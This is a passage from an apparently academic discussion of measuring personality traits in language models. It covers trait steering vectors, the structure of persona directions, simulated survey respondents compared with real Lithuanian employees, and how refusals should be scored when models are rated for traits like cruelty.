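Bhandari and colleagues found that the Big Five directions overlap. This should happen if one response style contaminated every trait, but a real general trait or the related meanings of the trait words could also cause it, so the overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Steering gives some evidence against a single approval style, in which the model generally resists looking bad. Feng and colleagues' "self-interested" vector had little effect, but at a strength of 2, the vectors for careless and nervous raised the model's scores from 3 to 96 and from 13 to 97. A general resistance should have held back those traits too. Whatever held back self-interest was more specific, and might have been either a learned refusal or a real disposition.

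Geng and colleagues examined far more traits. They kept 385 scales with two opposite ends, such as warm and cold, and computed a direction for each from responses written in character. Two components explained 59% of the variance among these directions. The first (37%) separates knowledgeable and precise characters from ignorant and vague ones, and the second (22%) separates warm and forgiving characters from cold and vengeful ones.

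The 385 directions could have something in common even though the average cosine between them was only 0.003, because the order of the two ends of each scale is arbitrary. Suppose every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.4 when both pointed towards the desirable end. If half of the scales ran from bad to good and half from good to bad, about half of the cosines would be +0.4 and half −0.4, so the average would be close to zero. The two components are better evidence, because reversing a scale does not change them.

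Geng and colleagues compared the model with people using crowdsourced ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. They correlated every pair of traits in the human ratings and every pair of directions in the model, and the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.77. Psychologists have long found warmth and competence in the impressions people form of each other, so the model has probably learned from text which traits people expect to go together.

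This supports neither a general response style nor a general trait of the model. Adding characters to the prompts had mostly stopped the model from refusing, so refusal probably didn't produce the two components. But a model can know that kind characters tend to be forgiving without being kind itself. The human ratings may also contain a halo effect, since averaging many raters removes their individual biases but not the ones they share. The main risk in steering is overcorrection. A callousness vector should contain a lot of coldness, which a researcher could remove by subtracting whatever many trait vectors share.

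### Simulated survey respondents

A model's answers can also be too closely connected when it plays a particular person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer the same 68 questions as those employees. The original sample of 263 people had completed 12 subscales on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance.

The simulated respondents were more coherent than real ones and used less of the rating scale. The standard deviation within each respondent's answers averaged 0.79, compared with 1.19 in people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects, such as whether attitudes to change affect performance through engagement, and found that four were statistically significant in the simulated data but absent in the human data.

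A preference for moderate answers would explain the narrow range, but it wouldn't by itself create those links. They may instead come from a halo effect, where the models rate an enthusiastic employee as good at everything. The performance questionnaire can test this, because it has no reverse-keyed items and one of its subscales measures counterproductive behaviour. A habit of agreeing would raise the scores for both good performance and counterproductive behaviour, while a halo effect would raise the performance scores and lower the counterproductive behaviour scores.

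The profiles did affect the answers. Changing an employee's role between managerial and non-managerial moved scores by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real employees in those roles. The audit therefore gives no evidence of a general trait in the models, though the narrow range of answers is some evidence of response style. The models were describing other people, so the extra coherence reflects how they portray people.

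### Scoring refusals both ways

Since the evidence doesn't support one answer for every trait, researchers should decide before measuring whether a refusal counts as part of the trait, and report the score both ways. The choice can change which model scores higher. In this invented example, a judge scores two models for cruelty from 0 to 100 on the same requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
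| Requests refused | 60% | 10% |
| Average cruelty of the answers | 50 | 25 |
| Score if refusals count as 0 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Score for answers only | 50 | 25 |

Model A looks slightly less cruel than the other model if refusals count and twice as cruel if they don't. A company choosing a model for its customers may care most about the first score, which reflects how much cruelty users would see. A researcher needs the second score to study what might happen if a jailbreak or further training removed the refusals, although removing them could also change the answers. The second score should cover only requests that both models answered, because Model A may have refused the worst ones.

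The definition also has to state whether a refusal counts as evidence for or against the trait. Declining to write an insult suggests low cruelty, but declining to comfort someone in distress may suggest high callousness. It also needs a rule for partial refusals and a separate count of caveats. These decisions have to come first. For example, Contreras's guardedness scale combined refusal with an impersonal manner, which made its low correlation with human ratings hard to interpret.

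The same rule applies to persona vectors. A researcher can build one vector that includes refusals as examples of the trait or its opposite, and another that leaves refusals out and uses only answers. The researcher can then report the cosine similarity between the two vectors and how each affects refusal. If the vectors are nearly identical and steer the model in the same way, it makes little practical difference whether refusals count as part of that trait.
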